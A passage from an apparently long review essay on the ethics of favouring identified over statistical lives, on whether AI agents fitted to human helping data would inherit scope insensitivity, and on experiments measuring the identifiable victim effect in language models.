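The dispute about identification has consequences for health spending. *Identified Versus Statistical Lives*, a collection of essays edited by Cohen, Daniels and Eyal (2015), links the preference for identified people to spending on treatment rather than prevention. In the debate over HIV in Africa, for example, some ethicists argued for prevention because it could save more lives. The philosopher Johann Frick argued that people who were already sick had a special claim to help, partly because they were identified.

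In *The normative significance of identifiability*, Żuradzki (2018) explains Frick's reasoning with an example in which a million children will die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralyzed leg. The other would cure each child completely if it worked, but it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing for each child, who would then die. With this second vaccine, about 1,000 children would probably die.

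Frick's argument is a form of contractualism, the view that we should act in ways we can justify to each person affected. If nobody knows which children the riskier vaccine will fail, each child has good reason to prefer a tiny risk of death to certain paralysis. Doctors can therefore justify the riskier vaccine to every child. In *Should We Wish Well to All?*, Hare (2016) similarly argues that we should do what is expected to be best for everybody.

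Now suppose doctors know that the riskier vaccine won't work for 1,000 particular children because of a gene they carry. The number of deaths is about the same, but each of these children can object that she will certainly die so that others can keep the use of a leg. No other child has as strong an objection, and contractualists don't let many weaker objections together outweigh a stronger one. Frick's view therefore favors the safer vaccine. He treats this as one consideration among several, so a large enough difference in the number of lives saved could outweigh it.

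Żuradzki objects that the right choice would then depend on how easily doctors can find out who has the gene. If a test is cheap, they should use the safer vaccine, but if it is very expensive, they may use the riskier one and let about 1,000 children die. It seems odd for the price of a test to make this difference, especially if doctors could change which choice is right by not testing.

In *Risking Life and Limb*, a chapter in the 2015 collection, Otsuka argues that not knowing who will be harmed doesn't weaken the case for preventing the greater harm. He would discount an objection by the chance that *someone* will suffer the harm, not by each individual's chance. The riskier vaccine would almost certainly fail at least one child, so on this approach the objection to it keeps nearly its full strength even if doctors don't know who that child will be.

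Otsuka's approach creates a problem if we also refuse to add up people's claims. Vaccinating enough children against a serious but nonfatal disease will probably kill someone through a rare side effect. If that death outweighs any number of milder illnesses, we would have to stop vaccinating. Adding up the benefits avoids this problem, but it also removes Frick's reason to favor identified people.

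Other defenses apply in narrower circumstances. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, at first saw no moral reason to favor identified people but came to think that reasonable people can disagree. One of his arguments, as Żuradzki describes it, concerns concentrated risk. Suppose that without help Alice will certainly die, and so will one of four other women, but we can prevent only one of the deaths. Each of the four has a 75% chance of surviving without help, so fairness may favor Alice.

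But Żuradzki points out that the same reasoning can favor unidentified people. If Anthony and four others will all die without help, and we can save either Anthony or one of the four at random, choosing the second option gives each of the four a 25% chance of survival instead of none. Charity appeals are often more like this case, because the people in the statistics need help as badly as the person in the photograph.

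In *Obligations to Merely Statistical People*, Hare (2012) defends a preference for identified people when there is no fact about which unidentified person we would have saved. In that case, helping the unidentified group means slightly improving several people's chances, and he thinks it is better to do something very good for one person. But he holds that our duty to save two statistical people is stronger than our duty to save one identified person, so his argument works only as a tiebreaker.

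The most recent defense, *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* (Zameska 2025), depends on whether the victim exists. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a person or destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Both options have the same chance of killing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because we know there is a person in front of the gun and we owe that person a justification, while there may be nobody in the box.

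On this account, identification matters only as evidence that a real person is at risk. That may help justify rescuing a trapped miner before paying for safety measures that might protect nobody. It doesn't justify favoring Rokia over millions of hungry people in Malawi, who were just as real. It also doesn't justify giving a housing charity more because it has already chosen a family whose identity donors will never learn, a kind of identification Żuradzki calls meaningless.

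### Which patterns can people defend?

These arguments lead to different verdicts on the patterns, depending on what the donor's money achieves.

| Pattern | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Giving less for eight children than for one when the same sum saves them all | Almost every view condemns it | The additional children give no one a reason to want a smaller gift |
| Spending public money as if each additional life mattered less | Almost every view condemns it | People who didn't know which group they would be in would reject the policy |
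| Choosing to save one stranger instead of several | Some views defend it | Taurek allows a coin toss or a personal preference to decide |
| Favoring an identified person over a statistical one | Some views defend it | She may have a stronger individual claim, but a photograph alone doesn't give her one |
| Giving the same when more people are in need | Depends on the facts | It is reasonable if each dollar still buys the same help |
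| Giving the same when each dollar saves more people | Depends on the facts | A fixed budget or a wish for warm glow can explain it, but valuing lives less in a larger group can't justify it |
| Preferring to save a larger share of a smaller group | Depends on the facts | The share may affect how much good the help does |

The share of people helped can matter for practical reasons. Vaccinating 90 of a village's 100 people might stop an outbreak and protect the other ten, while vaccinating 200 people in a town of 10,000 probably wouldn't. Without that benefit, choosing the village only means that 110 fewer people are protected.

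## Would an artificial agent fitted to human helping data inherit them?

An agent fitted to data on human helping would probably inherit scope insensitivity, because most of the data show it. It would inherit the identifiable victim effect or the singularity effect only if its particular data contained them. What it inherits also depends on how it is fitted. Suppose a foundation wants software to divide its money between appeals and has records of how thousands of people responded to similar ones. It could train the software to copy those people's choices, to pursue the values that best explain the choices, or to pursue the values people would have acted on if they had made no mistakes.

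### Copying the choices

In imitation learning, a program learns to predict what a person would do in each situation and then does the same. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this requires no assumption that the person chose well. A program trained on the flood payments would reproduce them, along with their scope exponent (β) of about 0.19.

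An agent fitted to human helping data would inherit whatever patterns the data contain. If it were trained on the individual choices from the large replications, it would show little or no identifiable victim effect. If its designers tuned it to match published averages, publication bias would probably make it favor named victims more. Training on responses to appeals shown one at a time could produce an agent that gives less to seven children than to one, while training on side-by-side choices would tend to produce one that gives more to the seven.

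A program can also copy people's typical behavior without copying how they vary. In the sham condition of Hu and colleagues' experiment, students chose the more generous division on about 15% of trials. A program that reproduced the frequencies of their choices would be generous equally often. One that always made the most likely choice would be generous only on trials where most students were, which could be very few.

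Centaur is the best-known model built to imitate human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and they trained the model to predict only those choices, not the instructions around them. In all but one experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' specialized models did. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

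Binz and colleagues list 40 kinds of task in Centaur's training data, including slot-machine games, gambles, memory tests and sorting shapes, but none involves giving to or helping other people. They say they want to add social psychology and economic games later. They did test Centaur on economic games and on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and it predicted people's choices well in both. But they report only an overall measure of fit for each experiment, which doesn't show whether the number of lives affects Centaur's predictions as it affects people's choices. If Centaur reproduces human patterns of giving, it must have learned them from Llama's original training text or generalized from other kinds of choice.

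*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about treating Centaur's predictive success as evidence that it works like a human mind. These concerns matter most for a program that copies human giving when an appeal lies outside its data. Value functions that fit small groups equally well can diverge widely for large ones, so a program could match every gift in the usual experiments and still give very differently from people in a famine.

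### Treating choices as values

Other researchers try to recover the values behind the choices. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, and economists have a similar method called structural estimation. Researchers in both fields look for a formula that scores outcomes, called a utility function, under which people's choices look nearly rational. An agent can then maximize that function in situations that nobody in the data faced. Rawat and Rust describe a team that estimated travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used the estimates to recommend better routes.

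"Nearly" rational allows for random mistakes, which modelers usually represent with a softmax rule. These mistakes do little damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the modeler misjudges how random people are, the estimated values are rescaled. In the formula help = k × N^β, this would change k but not β. But if people pursue a slightly wrong goal, the agent's estimated values are only about as good a guide as the people's own behavior.

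People underpay for 10,000 lives more often than they overpay, so the errors from scope insensitivity don't cancel out, and the method builds the pattern into the utility function. An economist fitting the flood payments this way could conclude that saving N people together is worth N^0.19 times as much as saving one.

By this formula, saving 10,000 people is worth about 5.8 times as much as saving one. If the agent adds up the values of separate projects, it will prefer six projects that save one person each to one project that saves 10,000. Its choices will also depend on how a charity describes its work.

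| Description of the same 10,000 people | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 10,000 | 10,000^0.19 | 5.8 |
| Ten groups of 1,000 | 10 × 1,000^0.19 | 37 |
| A hundred groups of 100 | 100 × 100^0.19 | 240 |
| 10,000 individuals | 10,000 × 1^0.19 | 10,000 |

A charity could raise its score more than sixfold by listing ten districts separately. The modeler could prevent this by applying the exponent to the total number of people the agent ever saves, but then, after saving 10,000 people, the agent would value the next person about one nine-thousandth as much as the first. The flood payments don't favor either rule, because participants were never asked to value two projects together.

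Hardly anyone who saw both options would save six people instead of 10,000, so a program that had copied people's answers to that question would save the 10,000. The agent with estimated values saves the six because it compares projects using a formula fitted to payments for single projects.

An agent that maximizes estimated values can also be more extreme than the people it learned from. Suppose someone really values the six rescues at 6 and the large project at 5.8. With the softmax parameter λ at 0.5, they would choose the six rescues about 53% of the time, while an agent that always picks the higher value would choose them every time.

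Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in language models in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model is trained to earn high scores. They simulated biased feedback by making three out of every four comparisons favor an answer that showed a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. After ordinary training, the model gave the unbiased answer only about 2% of the time, although a quarter of the comparisons had favored it. The paper lists scope insensitivity among the biases that can distort human feedback, so a modest tendency among the people giving feedback might become nearly universal in the model's answers.

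### From one recipient to many

Hu and colleagues and Bas and colleagues estimated altruism weights from choices about a single partner, so these weights can't pass on scope insensitivity. An agent that used the weights from Bas and colleagues would still inherit people's selectivity about who seems needy or deserving.

A modeler might multiply the value of helping one person by N. The model would then predict 10,000 times as much help for 10,000 people as for one, whereas people who follow N^0.19 give 5.8 times as much, so the prediction is too high by a factor of about 1,700. In the flood task, where the power curve gives £12,000 for one life, the model would predict £120 million for 10,000 lives.

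That is a terrible prediction of what people would pay, though it may be a better guide to what an agent should value.

Modelers can also create a pattern by leaving out a variable. In the HelpAge India mailing, letters about a named individual raised 110% more than letters about an unnamed group. Suppose the group had ten people and the name caused the whole difference. A modeler who recorded only the number of people would estimate a β of −0.32 and build an agent with compassion fade, even though the donors had not reacted to the number.

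### The same gifts from different values

Even with the right features in the model, gifts may not reveal how much people care, because they also depend on how much giving costs the donor. Suppose a donor cares in proportion to the number of people a project helps, so a gift of *g* to a project for N people is worth N × *g* to her. Giving it costs her g^c/c, where a higher *c* means that the cost climbs more steeply. Her satisfaction is

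N × g − g^c/c

A slightly larger gift adds satisfaction at a rate of N and adds cost at a rate of g^(c−1). She does best to give until these are equal, which happens when

g = N^(1/(c−1))

If *c* is about 6.3, her gifts follow N^0.19. She looks strongly insensitive to scope, yet she cares equally about every person.

A donor who cares less about each additional person can make the same gifts as one who doesn't. If caring grows as N^a, the best gift is N^(a/(c−1)), so a smaller *a* with a smaller *c* can give the same exponent.

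| How caring grows | Cost exponent *c* | Gift for 10,000 people, relative to one | Caring about 10,000 people, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| N^0.19 | 2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| N^0.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 100 |
| N | 6.3 | 5.8 | 10,000 |

No experiment that varies only N can distinguish these donors. But an agent that spends a foundation's money doesn't have a donor's personal costs, so its designers might copy only the donors' caring. An agent with the last donor's values would respond fully to numbers, while one with the first donor's values would still treat 10,000 people as worth less than six separate rescues.

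A *c* of 6.3 means that doubling a gift makes it about 77 times as costly to the donor. The loss of money alone can't explain that increase when a gift rises from $10 to $20. The figure is more plausible if the cost includes breaking a mental budget for charity or feeling that one has done more than one's share. The flood task is harder to explain because participants were spending imaginary public money, so reluctance to part with their own could not have held their payments down.

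A matching offer could separate the effect of caring from the effect of cost. If a sponsor doubles every gift, each pound a donor gives achieves twice as much, while the number of people stays the same. The first donor in the table would double her gift, but the last would raise hers by only 14%. An experiment that varied both the match and the number of people could therefore estimate *a* and *c* separately, as long as donors understood both figures and acted on them.

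### Separating values from errors

Donors may not act on the figures, because they barely notice them or misjudge what their money will do. Some researchers therefore estimate people's values together with a model of their mistakes.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A program could predict the smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what this person values. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to put extra weight on immediate rewards. In one test, a simulated person eats at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. A model that allows only for random mistakes infers a preference for donuts. The paper's model also allows for the possibility that the person may have given in to temptation on the way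 to the cafe, and puts the probability that they prefer the cafe at 0.59.

A modeler could treat giving in the same way. Suppose donors care in proportion to the number of people but register N people as only N^0.19. The flood payments would then reflect a misperception, and an agent built from this model would use the true number, so it would not inherit scope insensitivity. However, donors who perceive the number correctly and value it at N^0.19 would make the same payments, so the payments alone can't show which model is right. A constant misperception of numbers may leave no other clues, unlike temptation, which can show up in behavior such as walking towards the cafe but ending at the donut store.

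Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a related result for a person who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain rewards, like slot machines, and learns from wins and losses. If this person overlooks half of all wins, a machine that pays out 80% of the time will seem to pay out 40% of the time, and they will behave exactly like an unbiased player whose machine really pays out 40%. An observer who sees only which machines the two players choose can never tell them apart.

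Experiments can expose some biases but not others. A player with confirmation bias discounts losses on a machine they already believe in. If an experimenter makes that machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player will abandon it, but the biased one may keep playing. This test doesn't expose a player who overlooks wins, because that player notices losses as well as an unbiased player does. Biechy and colleagues did not study giving, but a donor who always shrinks large numbers in the same way resembles the player who overlooks wins, whose bias is also fixed, more than the one with confirmation bias.

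*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is more general. The paper divides behavior into a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The flood payments are therefore consistent with a rational minister who wants to pay exactly those amounts, with one who values all lives equally but handles numbers badly, and even with one who wants people to drown but always does the opposite of what would achieve it.

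Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. "She wants to do exactly what she does" takes little more code than a description of the minister's behavior, while a realistic account of human error would probably be much longer. Reversing both her wants and the planner also adds very little code, so an explanation in which she wants people to drown is almost as simple as one in which she is benevolent.

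More observations can't fix this, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. The modeler has to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which wants are likely or which choices count as mistakes. People often agree when they judge one another's mistakes, which the two researchers take as a sign that people share such assumptions. For example, nobody believes that the ministers wanted people to drown. But shared assumptions are less useful for choosing between N and N^0.19, since reasonable people disagree about whether giving a similar amount to a larger crisis is a mistake.

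*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate that if a modeler assumes the wrong account of how people choose, the values estimated from their choices are almost always wrong too. The alternative is to learn from data how values lead to behavior, but this requires examples in which people's values are already known. Researchers can create such examples by giving players a goal in a game, but they can't assign what a donor really wants when she reads about a famine.

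### Corrections and their assumptions

One correction is to train the agent on side-by-side comparisons, which usually make people more sensitive to numbers. But a simple choice shows only which option someone prefers, not by how much. Someone who would rather save 10,000 people than one could have a β of 0.19 or of 1. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who gradually learn to choose well. Without further assumptions, an observer can work out which option they like best in each situation but not how they rank or value the others.

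To estimate β, researchers need comparisons that force a trade-off. They could ask people what chance of saving 10,000 people would be as good as saving one person for certain. The answer is 0.01% if β is 1 and about 17% if β is 0.19. But people who dislike risk would also ask for a higher chance. Researchers could instead look at how often people choose the smaller group by mistake. Under a softmax rule, the log odds of choosing 100 lives over ten are ten times the log odds of choosing ten over one if β is 1, but only about 1.5 times if β is 0.19. This works only if people make enough mistakes to measure and the softmax rule correctly describes why they make them.

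Designers who train an agent on comparisons also assume that people's values show more clearly when they see both options. But in Erlandsson's experiments, comparison brought out a preference for fellow citizens. A designer who accepts the greater sensitivity to numbers but rejects this preference is relying on a moral view that doesn't come from the data.

Designers could state that moral view openly and require the agent to count every life equally, which sets β to 1. They would still need a value for each life, and with scope-insensitive data the estimate depends heavily on the method. The payment for one person in the UK suggests about £13,200. A least-squares line through zero, fitted to all six average payments, gives about £7.80 because the largest projects dominate the fit. An agent using the £13,200 value would pay over £140 million to save 10,812 people, and an agent using the £7.80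 value would pay that amount to save one person.

Deciding how much to spend separately from where to spend it is therefore safer. The foundation could set a £1 million budget and have the agent save as many people as possible with it, so the agent would need no price per life. This assumes that the value of lives adds up, which Taurek denied, and that the foundation cares only about the number saved. For a private donor who gives partly for the warm glow, the rule might override something she wants instead of correcting a mistake.

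The third correction keeps the human choices but gives less weight during training to those that look biased. Horter and colleagues did this by having a language model judge how likely each comparison was to reflect a cognitive bias. With three out of four comparisons still biased, the share of unbiased answers rose from about 2% to 68%, which is higher than the 42% the model scored before any of this training.

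The improvement depended on how accurately the judge detected each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than after ordinary training, but the share barely changed for the four on which it did little better than chance. The test questions also had known correct answers, which charity appeals usually lack. If someone recommends a $50 gift for both a small crisis and a large one, the judge would have to work out whether they ignored the difference in scale or noticed that $50 buys the same medicine in both places.

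Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's choices. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This defense is good for errors in probability but weaker for giving. Large replications have failed to find the identifiable victim effect, so a model that learned about it from the early literature might discount sound choices to correct a bias that most donors don't have.

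## Do language models show the same patterns?

A language model learns from human writing, including charity appeals, news stories about single victims and psychology papers about both. Developers then usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Either stage could teach a model to favor identified victims or to neglect numbers. Researchers can test for these patterns by showing models the appeals from the original experiments and asking the models how much they would give.

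### One child or a set of statistics

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran ten such experiments on 16 models from nine developers, collecting 51,955 usable answers in March and April 2026. Raiyan asked each model to imagine that it had earned $5 for completing a survey and to choose how many whole dollars to donate.

The first experiment used the letter about Rokia, the letter about famine in Africa, and variations on each. Models gave an average of $4.06 to an identified child and $3.79 after reading statistics (*d* = 0.22). People in the original experiment gave $2.83 and $1.17, so the models were more generous overall but favored the child much less.

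Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the child, two gave significantly less, and six showed no significant difference. The table shows results for some of the models.

| Model | Gift to an identified child | Gift after statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
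| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

The $5 limit makes some of these results hard to interpret. Five models gave the full $5 every time they read about a child, and two of them also gave $5 every time they read statistics. Those two might still favor the child if they had more to give. The limit also inflates *d* when answers bunch at $5. In a later experiment, LLaMA 3 70B Instruct had a *d* of 6.37, mainly because it gave almost every child exactly $5. Claude Opus 4.6 has a *d* of −0.30 in the table even though its two averages are only five cents apart.

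The number of answers is also misleading. Kimi K2.5's result comes from 35 answers, compared with 130 for most models. Many of those 130 are probably repeats, because Raiyan used five versions of each letter and, for most of the data, showed each version to a model ten times. For all 13 models with complete results in that part of the data, both averages are exact multiples of 20 cents, such as $4.20 and $3.40. We would expect this if a model gave the same amount every time it saw the same letter. If so, each comparison is between five stories and five sets of statistics, but the significance tests for individual models treat every answer as independent.

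A fairer test counts each model once. Without LLaMA 3 8B Base, which often failed to answer in the required format, the average gap is 43 cents (p ≈ .02). As a group, these models therefore seem to favor the child, at least in these letters.

It is less clear how strongly language models show the identifiable victim effect. Raiyan ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random their answers are. The pooled *d* was 0.24 at the lower temperature and 0.10 at the higher one, which supplied three-quarters of the answers. Weighting the two values by the number of answers gives an average of about 0.13, well below the headline figure of 0.22. In some models, the effect reversed between temperatures. GPT-5.2 favored the child at the lower temperature (*d* = 0.44) and the statistics at the higher one (*d* = −1.57), while GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite (−0.39 and 2.64).

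Raiyan concludes that the effect is about twice as large in models as in people, using a human benchmark of *d* = 0.10 from Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. But the later reanalysis of the same studies put the human effect close to zero, and by that standard the models have a bias that most people lack. The original experiment with Rokia's letter found a *d* of about 0.9, roughly four times the effect in models.

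The choice of story matters at least as much as the benchmark. Raiyan's last experiment compared a seriously ill girl in Appalachia, Moldova or Mali with statistics about children in the same region. The *d* was 1.26 for Appalachia, 1.14 for Moldova and 0.99 for Mali, several times larger than with the famine letters. But every appeal asked for money for "the medical treatment described below", and the statistical versions described no treatment. A model might have given more to the girl because the purpose of the gift was clearer.

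Another experiment added details about a single victim one at a time. Saying that the victim was seven raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding her sex, then her name, then her home town lowered it to $3.27, and only a full life story brought it back up to $3.62. A name alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why models favor the child.

### One victim, eight or three million

Raiyan also varied the number of hungry children from a single child to three million. The average gift fell from $3.29 to $2.38, which gives a scope exponent (β) of about −0.02. A fall in the total gift is compassion fade, though Raiyan calls it psychophysical numbing. The number of victims explained only 6% of the variation in gifts and had no effect on some models' gifts.

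The appeal for one victim named a six-year-old, Amara, while an appeal for 100,000 named nobody, so some of the fall in giving could be an identifiable victim effect. Raiyan describes a fairly steady decline across the range, which Amara's name can't explain on its own. The appeals varied the number in need but not what a dollar would achieve, so giving the same amount each time would have been reasonable, though giving less as the number rose is harder to justify.

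A separate experiment compared one sick child with eight and found no singularity effect. When the appeal included full life stories, models gave an average of $3.60 for one child and $3.59 for eight. Without any details, the averages were $3.33 and $3.13. Identifying the children raised gifts to the group slightly more than gifts to the single child, the reverse of what Kogut and Ritov found in people.

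Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied choices instead of gifts. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, then looked for a score for each outcome that best predicted the choices. When the outcomes were numbers of lives in a particular country, the scores closely followed a logarithmic curve:

score = *a* × ln(N) + *b*

Each tenfold increase in lives therefore adds the same amount to the score. The values of *a* and *b* can differ between countries, and Mazeika and colleagues used them to calculate exchange rates. For GPT-4o, they report a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. If *a* is the same for both countries, the gap in score between one Japanese life and one American life is about the same as the gap between ten lives and one in either country. When the curve is flatter, it takes more lives to make up the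 same gap between countries, so scope insensitivity makes these exchange rates more extreme.

The curve is weaker evidence about how much a model values each additional life. Suppose a model values every life equally but compares numbers by their ratio, so it confuses 900 with 1,000 about as often as it confuses 9 with 10. It would make much the same choices as a model that values each additional life less than the one before.

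How a researcher asks the question can also change the curve. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine models how they would feel about winning or losing between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. When a model rated one amount at a time, the exponent relating its ratings to the amount was between 0.01 and 0.37. At those exponents, sixty times as much money makes the rating between 1.04 and about 4.5 times as strong. When two of the models rated all the amounts in one list, their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so their ratings were almost proportional to the amount.

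Marks and Vollberg tested only money and share prices, so we don't know whether ratings of lives would change in the same way. A model that sees a list can also easily spread its ratings evenly over the scale, regardless of what it values. The ratings didn't reliably explain what models chose. Five of the nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the safe option, even though their ratings of the same amounts were very uneven.

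Pictures can make models less sensitive to numbers. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, gave six models dilemmas in which acting would save some people and sacrifice others. The ratio of people saved to people sacrificed ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. With text alone, the probability that LLaMA-3.2-90B would act rose from about 0.1 to 0.6 over that range. When the same dilemma appeared in a video-game-like image, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

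The image included the written dilemma, and Yang and colleagues checked that the models could read it. When models first described the image in words and then decided from that description, they responded to numbers much as usual, so the extra detail in the scene doesn't explain the change. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were less affected than the others.

In a further test, Yang and colleagues varied the number of people along with their race, gender and profession. When the smaller Qwen model worked from a description, the number accounted for about 22% of the influence on its decisions and personal characteristics for 58%. When it worked from the image, the number's share fell to less than 5% and the share due to personal characteristics rose to 95%. This could matter for a model that reads illustrated charity appeals, though the images showed game characters rather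 than photographs of victims.

### Prompts that change the effect

Raiyan tested whether reasoning would make models more impartial. In one experiment, Raiyan told the model in some prompts to think step by step before answering, with different suggestions about what to consider.

| What the prompt told the model to consider | Gift to an identified child | Gift after statistics | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
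| No instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation and the effect of the donation | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| How the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

General step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the identifiable victim effect. Reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed it, mainly because the models gave 40 cents more after seeing statistics, and they did not give less to the child. In people, by contrast, deliberation has mostly reduced gifts to a single victim.

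The general instruction also told models to consider how many people they could help and the most effective use of charitable dollars, so it was not neutral. Surprisingly, it increased the preference for one child. Raiyan suggests that each step of reasoning reinforces the emotional pull of the story, but didn't analyze the reasoning to check. The prompt also told models to put the donation on the first line of their answer and their explanation on the last. A model that followed this format exactly would have named a sum before writing any reasons, unless it had reasoned privately first.

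*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested whether describing a purchase as being for pleasure or for practical use changed how often models picked the premium product. Neither extra reasoning nor a larger model consistently reduced the effect. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to the description than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest.

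Teaching models about the identifiable victim effect slightly widened the gap between what they gave to a named child and what they gave after reading statistics. After reading the lesson from the original experiments, they gave the child the same amount as before but gave 18 cents less after statistics. Raiyan presents this as a close match to the human result, but people responded to the lesson by giving less to Rokia. When asked, the models could identify the effect about 94% of the time. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to spot passages in news stories that could bias a reader, includes appeals built around one named victim. Because models can recognize the effect and still show it, a high score on *BAIT* would not show that a model resists such appeals.

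Raiyan also told models outright that people irrationally favor identified victims and that the models should give where their money would do the most good. The models still favored identified victims (*d* = 0.27), and the effect was not significantly smaller than with two milder descriptions of the research.

Raiyan also recommends showing both appeals at once as a remedy, but doing so widened the gap in models' giving from 16 cents to $1.19. When models saw one appeal at a time, they gave $2.94 to the child and $2.78 after seeing statistics. When they could divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the millions affected, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28. Side-by-side comparison may work differently in models than in people, since Israeli students who had to choose between one child and a group of seven mostly preferred the group. However, the seven children were also identified,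 unlike the millions helped by the fund.

Models gave less to the child when arithmetic problems came before the appeal than when questions about feelings did ($2.84 against $3.35), much as people do. Like the human version, the experiment had no condition without either task. Of these prompts, only the instruction to consider lives saved per dollar has good evidence behind it. Even with that instruction, models gave about the same for millions of hungry people as for one child, so it removed a preference for the child but did not make gifts proportional to need.

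### From answers to actions

A model gives up nothing when it makes an imagined donation, and it may not act on the preferences it expresses. In June 2026, Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first used each model's choices between outcomes, including different numbers of people or animals saved, to fit a score for each outcome. The scores predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

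The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models, which were not told what the sponsor had promised, judged pairs of entries. Entries written for an outcome the model had ranked highly beat entries for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing compared with having nothing at stake.

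The judges could detect differences in quality. Entries won 77% of the time when the prompt urged the model to do its best, and only 40.5% of the time when winning would fund something harmful. But even if the stakes don't affect a model's effort, they might still affect its decisions about where money should go. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier research by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice followed their preferences, but their task performance mostly didn't.

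Other results also suggest that the link depends on the task. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when a task would lead to a donation, models persisted with it longer for some recipients than for others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs, while errors about their partners' payoffs varied with the game and the model.

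*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2026 experiment on identified appeals in negotiations between models. One model held an imaginary $100 and was told to keep as much as possible, and another asked it for money. In half of the 1,049 games, the asking model appealed on behalf of one identifiable person, and in the other half on behalf of a group in a humanitarian crisis. Each model could send up to ten messages.

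The holders gave away an average of 19.8% of the money for one person and 22.0% for a group (*d* = −0.07). The difference was not significant, and a further test ruled out effects larger than 0.2 in either direction. Part of the difference arose because the requesting model had a technical failure on its first turn in 35 of the games about one person, and so received nothing. Without those games, the average for one person rises to about 21.2%.

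This is the best evidence that the effect doesn't appear in every setting where models handle money, but it has limits. The instruction to keep the money may have overridden any sympathy, and holders gave nothing in 47% of games. The two kinds of appeal also overlapped, since 44% of messages on behalf of a group named an individual, compared with 80% of messages on behalf of one person. Which model held the money mattered far more than the appeal, accounting for 47% of the variation in how much holders gave.

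Neither this experiment nor Raiyan's tests how a model would recommend dividing a real charity's budget. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) comes closer, with 3,000 written appeals modeled on crowdfunding campaigns, but it measures whether a name that suggests a particular race or gender changes how a model allocates aid. It doesn't measure the effect of naming a recipient at all.

### Human text, ratings or neither?

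Raiyan argues that training on human ratings amplifies the identifiable victim effect, perhaps because raters reward sympathetic answers. The main evidence comes from two versions of LLaMA 3 70B. The effect size (*d*) was 0.47 in the base model, trained only to predict text, and 1.38 in the version trained to follow instructions and please raters.

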